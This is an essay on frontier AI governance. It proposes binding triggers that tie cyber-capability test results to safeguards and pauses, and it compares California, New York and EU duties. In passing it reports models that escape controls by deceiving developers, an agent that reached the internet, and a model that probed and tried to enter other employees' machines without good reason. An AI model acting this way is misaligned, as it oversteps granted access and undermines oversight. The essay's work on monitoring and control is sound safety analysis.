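Suppose that on Monday, December 7, 2026, a large developer finds that its unreleased model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. The company plans to sell the model in America and Europe. It has signed the EU's Code and has promised in its published framework not to release such a model without adequate safeguards.

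| | Required on December 8 | Required later |
|---|---|---|
| California | Keep the promise not to release the model without safeguards | Include the risk in the next confidential summary, if staff use the model; publish a transparency report on release |
| New York | Nothing, because the law is not yet in force | From January 1, keep to the framework and make the required disclosures |
| EU | Continue to assess and reduce the risk; hold back the model if the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria | Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release; answer any official requests |
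| US executive order | Nothing | Nothing, though the company may offer the government access |

No official has to act on December 8, and probably none would know about the finding. A high test score is not a "critical safety incident" under California law. The term mainly covers actual harm, such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably count only if it involved that kind of deception and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

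European officials might learn of a problem sooner, but they too depend largely on the company. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had also notified the EU under the Act, so the dispute may be about when officials found out.

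If the developer had promised just to "review" a model at this level, its duty under California law for December 8 would be only to hold a review. It could also rewrite its framework without the state's approval, though California requires it to publish any material change and the reasons within 30 days. The EU's general duty to mitigate the risk would still apply, which is the main practical advantage of a standard the company did not write.

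### The argument over transparency

Supporters of transparency laws argue that legislators do not yet know enough to set good thresholds. Brookings describes California's approach as building an evidence base for later regulation without halting the development of an important technology. The biology tests show why this approach is attractive. A 2024 law prohibiting the release of any model that outscored experts on a written exam would soon have blocked almost every new frontier model, even though the trial with novices suggests that many of them were little practical help in a laboratory.

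Thresholds in a statute are also much harder to revise than those in a company's policy, even for good reason. New York's governor raised a related objection to the original RAISE bill, saying it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine). Companies cannot tell whether they are complying with a duty that is both demanding and vague.

Publication has some value even if legislators never add a threshold. Outsiders can compare companies' promises, employees have legal protection if they report a danger, and prosecutors have a text to enforce.

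Critics can reply that such laws mostly produce more reports. California requires developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but gives the office no power to delay a model in response. The public cannot request these summaries, so outsiders cannot easily press for action if officials do nothing. Jon Day's complaint about reports thrown over a wall applies to these summaries too.

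Accuracy is another weakness. In November, three European organisations, joined by several researchers and members of the European Parliament, warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on what providers declare about themselves. In an open letter, summarised by Uuk, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, a regulator learns only what a company has chosen to measure and disclose, and the companies with the weakest testing may appear the safest.

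None of these laws requires an official to respond to a capability finding, so the critics are right on that point. But the laws are more than advisory, because a broken promise can now lead to a fine and the EU can order a recall. The argument for starting with transparency is convincing while measurement is poor, but it assumes that governments will use what they learn to write stronger rules.

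It is doubtful that state AI reporting requirements in the United States will last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden certain state laws, according to Pillsbury. If Congress passed such a bill without a strong federal reporting requirement, developers could lose the duty to report before anyone had used the reports to set a standard.

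## How to tie evaluation results to binding action

No law yet requires an official to act on a capability finding, but most parts of such a rule already exist. OpenAI has a definition of dangerous cyber capability that evaluators can test against, American banking law has a strict override, and the flood plan in Bangladesh had money set aside. The table combines parts like these into one trigger for a developer's cyberattack tests. All its figures are illustrative. Astra has already reached OpenAI's Critical level, so the example suits a developer with less capable models.

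| Part | Term in the example |
|---|---|
| Measure | The longest attack the model completes in at least half of its attempts, in hours of a skilled person's work |
| Level | Prepare at 210 hours and stop at 590, on the assumption that serious danger begins at 1,000 |
| Standard of proof | The model has reached a level unless tests show with 95% confidence that it has not |
| Testing interval | Every three months, and before staff or customers get a new model |
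| Who declares it met | An outside evaluator |
| Default action | At 210 hours, build the safeguards; at 590, stop training for greater capability and give nobody new access |
| Deadline | Seven days to start building; 24 hours to stop |
| Override | The board's safety committee, with a regulator's agreement, for 30 days at a time; it publishes its reasons within a week |
| Reserve | Named staff, money and computing power for six months of work on safeguards |
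| Review | Every 12 months; any loosening takes effect six months later |

The rule has two levels so that the developer can respond to early, uncertain evidence with a fairly cheap step.

### Choosing the measure

A percentage score cannot keep doubling because it stops at 100%, but the length of an attack can, provided evaluators can build long enough tasks.

Measurements taken during training are cheaper but easier to sidestep. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes a dispute over perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants to use to set a shared limit. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which comes later and may be more dangerous. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text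 about equally well but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Each company also measures perplexity on its own private code, so outsiders cannot compare the results.

Developers can game a test of attacks too, by training a model on similar tasks. Evaluators can keep the targets secret and replace them regularly, but this is expensive. Having a skilled person carry out a hundred attacks of 210 hours each, to time them, would take 21,000 hours, or about twelve years of one person's work. Asking experts to estimate the times would save most of that work but make the level less exact. If the test measures the ability well, a developer that deliberately keeps its models at 200 hours is not cheating, because the rule exists to keep models below the dangerous level.

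The test should also use the strongest arrangement of models that anyone is likely to try. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. A developer's own researchers may use far larger teams of agents than its customers do. OpenAI, for example, had 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

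### Proof and false alarms

Suppose the evaluator gives a model 20 different attacks of about 210 hours each. The model stays below the level only if the results show, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed in fewer than half of all such attacks. By a standard calculation, this means it can succeed in at most five of the 20. Six successes would start the preparations, even though six is well under half of 20.

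This standard produces many false alarms when the test is small. A model with a true success rate of 35% sets off a 20-task test about three times in four. With 100 tasks, the limit rises to 41 successes, and the same model sets off the test only about 9% of the time. A developer that wants fewer false alarms can therefore pay for a larger test.

If the evaluator instead had to prove that the model succeeds at least half the time, it would need 15 successes out of 20. The evaluator would then miss a model with a true success rate of 60% about seven times in eight. Both calculations assume that success at one task does not make success at another more likely, which is optimistic if the tasks are similar.

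### Setting the early-warning margin

The preparation level depends on how fast the ability grows and how long the developer needs to respond. Let D be the time the ability takes to double, S the time needed to build safeguards and T the interval between tests. In the worst case, a model reaches the level just after a test. Nobody finds out until the next test, T months later, and the safeguards take another S months. The ability keeps growing throughout, so the level should be no higher than this share of the dangerous one:

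2^(−(T + S)/D)

If tests run every three months and safeguards take six, up to nine months can pass between the ability reaching the trigger and the safeguards being ready. An ability that doubles every four months can double 2.25 times in that period, growing by a factor of about 4.8. The trigger should therefore be set at 2^(−9/4), or about 21%, of the dangerous level, which is 210 hours in the example.

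| Ability doubles every | Safeguards take | Tests run every | Preparation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 21% |
| 2 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4.4% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 1 month | 30% |
| 2 months | 6 months | 1 month | 8.8% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 3 months | 50% |
| 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | 25% |

If the doubling time falls to two months, the level drops from 210 hours to 44. If a developer kept the old level, its models could in the worst case reach nearly five times the dangerous level before the safeguards were ready. Nobody has published a reliable doubling time for cyberattack ability, so these figures are only illustrative. But METR's October estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before suggests that such a change could happen within a year or so. The evaluator should therefore re-estimate the doubling time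 at every test and use the fastest plausible figure.

Shortening the time it takes to build safeguards by a month raises the trigger level exactly as much as shortening the time between tests by a month, but developers can usually cut more time from building safeguards. If the company's models already exceed the newly calculated level, work on safeguards should start at once.

The formula assumes that the test finds a model's full ability, but Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, doubts that any test team can do this. If attackers using a team of agents could carry out attacks 4.3 times as long as the evaluator's single agent could, the 21% would fall to about 5%. The 4.3 ratio comes from a different kind of measure and may not apply here, but testing with teams of agents would avoid most of the problem.

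The level for stopping is simpler to set because it only has to allow for growth between two tests, not for growth while engineers work on safeguards. With tests three months apart and a four-month doubling time, it should be 2^(−3/4), or 59%, of the dangerous level. With a two-month doubling time, it falls to 35%. A developer whose safeguards are ready before its models reach the stopping level need not stop for long, if at all.

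Google has already used an early warning of this kind. In March 2025 it reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. Google thought a version released in the next few months might reach the critical level, so it sped up work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues welcome the disclosure but find it "chilling" that Google alone set the threshold and decided how to respond.

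### Default actions and review gates

At 590 hours, the developer stops training its models to be more capable and gives nobody outside the secure research environment access to the new model. It continues work on safeguards. OpenAI made a similar distinction in August, when it moved its paused research on Astra to more secure systems and prioritized safety and alignment work.

OpenAI already expects staff to pause an activity by default if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Even then, people can be slow to decide. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, people promptly began to review the alert about the agent that reached the internet in September, but the work stopped only two and a half hours later. If the alert was top-priority, staff missed their deadline by about two hours.

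OpenAI now has a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also cuts off frontier models if the system itself fails. Capability tests should default to caution in the same way. If the evaluator has no valid result by the due date, the developer should have to act as if the model had reached the capability level that triggers action. Otherwise, a developer could avoid having to act by delaying the test.

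A review gate, by contrast, applies when a company wants to move a model to wider use. OpenAI distinguishes research in isolation, use by its own staff and release to customers, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. Before staff can use a model for everyday work, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and replays records from the company's coding tool to see how the model tends to behave. Allowing staff use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code.

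Gates have to come this early because, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out, testing before release does not catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. A model can also become dangerous while it waits at a gate, so the three-monthly test applies even if nobody has asked to move it past the gate.

Once a developer has stopped, it needs to know what would allow it to continue. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, argues that a pause should last long enough for a company to meet a safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. A safety case can serve as that standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to "a given context", so a case for internal use does not cover release to customers.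 *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to developing a system as well as deploying it.

In the example, the developer would have to argue that customers cannot get serious help with attacks from the model, that thieves cannot steal it and that it cannot break out on its own. Each argument would list its evidence and assumptions, and somebody would monitor those assumptions. If an assumption failed, permission to continue would lapse, much as OpenAI stopped work in September when it found that a model could reach the internet.

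A motivated team can probably write a persuasive safety case for almost any model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper describes a practical check, in which a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, attacks the safeguards and approves them only if it fails to break them.

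### Overrides, reserves and revision

Some departures from the rule would be justified, for example if attackers were already using a flaw that only the new model could repair quickly. The board's safety committee could then ask the regulator to allow limited use of the model for 30 days. Within a week, the committee would have to publish the test result, its reasons, the safeguards in place and the names of those who approved the override. Details that would help attackers would go only to the regulator.

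The reserve exists because money and staff are hardest to find when the company is busy with a launch. Anthropic once said several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" for a reasonable chance of having its ASL-3 safeguards ready in time. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk-management work before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. In the example, a developer that keeps nearly finished safeguards on hand could cut the response time from six months to one. This would raise the preparation level from 21% to 50% of the dangerous level and prevent some false alarms, which would offset part of the reserve's cost. Some of the safeguards may still prove useless for the models that eventually arrive.

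Any fixed rule will also become outdated, in AI probably within a year. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally reviews the framework it wrote for California and the EU at least once every 12 months. The example uses the same review interval. Stricter terms take effect immediately, but looser ones take effect after six months, so the developer cannot relax the rule for a model that is about to trigger it. If a term proves needlessly strict, the developer can use the override during those six months. This arrangement will sometimes delay a harmless product, but the developer should accept that if it wants others to rely on its promise.

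### Who should hold the trigger

Letting the developer decide whether a model has reached a capability level is the cheapest option, and the developer is also the best informed. Its staff can test a model the day it is ready, without sending secrets outside the company. But under a framework like OpenAI's, the leaders who make the decision would also bear its consequences, which gives them an incentive not to declare that a model has reached a level.

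A board is somewhat less tied to the launch schedule. OpenAI's safety committee also has outside backing. California and Delaware made oversight by its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of their agreements on the company's new business structure (Fortune, 2025). The committee is therefore well suited to hold the power to override, but poorly suited to make the finding itself, since directors work part-time and rely on the company's staff for the facts.

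Outside evaluators can test a model directly if they have enough access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. The arrangement has procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Kaplan also proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies. For their findings to trigger the default action, embedded evaluators would need a contract that requires it. The developer would have to pay fees, commit staff time and accept some risk of leaks.

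Heavy consequences could make evaluators less candid. An evaluator who knows that a sixth success will cost the developer millions may find a reason not to count it, and the developer's employees may stop mentioning their worries informally. The example reduces this pressure because crossing the lower level leads only to preparation, and because the evaluator reports a count of successes instead of an opinion about danger. The contract should also stop the developer from dismissing an evaluator over a finding, and a second team should repeat some tests chosen at random. Employees would still have reason to be guarded, so evaluators also need a way to report doubts without triggering automatic consequences.

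An insurer would have its own money at stake and could charge less to a developer that accepted the trigger. But no insurer can cover the largest losses. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% probability and would cost $100 billion, but the policy pays at most $1 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $20 million, compared with $2 billion for society. The insurer would therefore offer a discount of at most $20 million for removing the whole risk, which is little compared with the cost of delaying a leading model. Insurance looks more useful for ordinary cyber losses, where companies make enough claims for insurers to learn what prevents such losses.

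Only a regulator can bind a developer that refuses to take part. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considered giving supervisory authorities enforcement powers and requiring licences for frontier models. OpenAI has since proposed stronger public institutions that would test models before release and support independent assessors. This approach requires new legislation and scarce technical staff, and it exposes decisions to politics. When the White House restricted GPT-5.6 in June 2026, Sam Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). A regulator with that much discretion can be as unpredictable as a company. American bank supervisors also delayed action when the law left them a choice.

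It is probably best for an outside evaluator to make the finding, for the developer to carry out the default action, and for the developer's board to need a regulator's agreement before departing from that action. The United States has no regulator with that role, so a developer there could begin with the evaluator and the board. It could also put the trigger in the framework it publishes under California law. The state could then prove a breach much more easily than a failure to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

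### Signals that should stay advisory

Many important signals do not yet point to a particular action. Examples include a rise in the share of tests that models recognise as tests, new forecasts of when AI will automate research, and unfamiliar behaviour in a single model. A binding rule for these signals would force the developer to guess at a response, and people would soon ignore the rule.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems that lack a scientific or technical consensus from those where experts agree on what to do but organisations have not done it. Triggers suit the second kind, such as when a developer knows it should isolate a dangerous model but keeps putting it off and needs a deadline. A developer that does not know what a strange result means needs time and more research instead.

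An open-ended signal can later become a test. Before OpenAI returned a model built for long tasks to internal use, it replayed cases in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The new monitoring caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. In one case, after a computing resource disappeared, the model began exploring other live machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. Nobody would have thought to write a threshold for that behaviour in advance, but staff could test for it once they had seen it.

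A duty to respond would keep such signals from being reported and then ignored. The evaluator, or any employee, would send a finding to a named executive, who would have 30 days to answer in writing. The executive could act, order more research or decline to act, but any answer would have to state what further evidence would change the decision. That evidence could then be used to define a new trigger.

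The duty could easily produce many polite refusals, as the British government's experience with unread scans suggests. Limiting evaluators to perhaps five findings a quarter would make them choose the most important. A shared record would also let them resubmit a finding when new evidence arrived, since two weak signals can together justify action that neither would alone. Government scanners could use the same procedure for developments outside any one company, with a minister taking the executive's role and publishing the reply.
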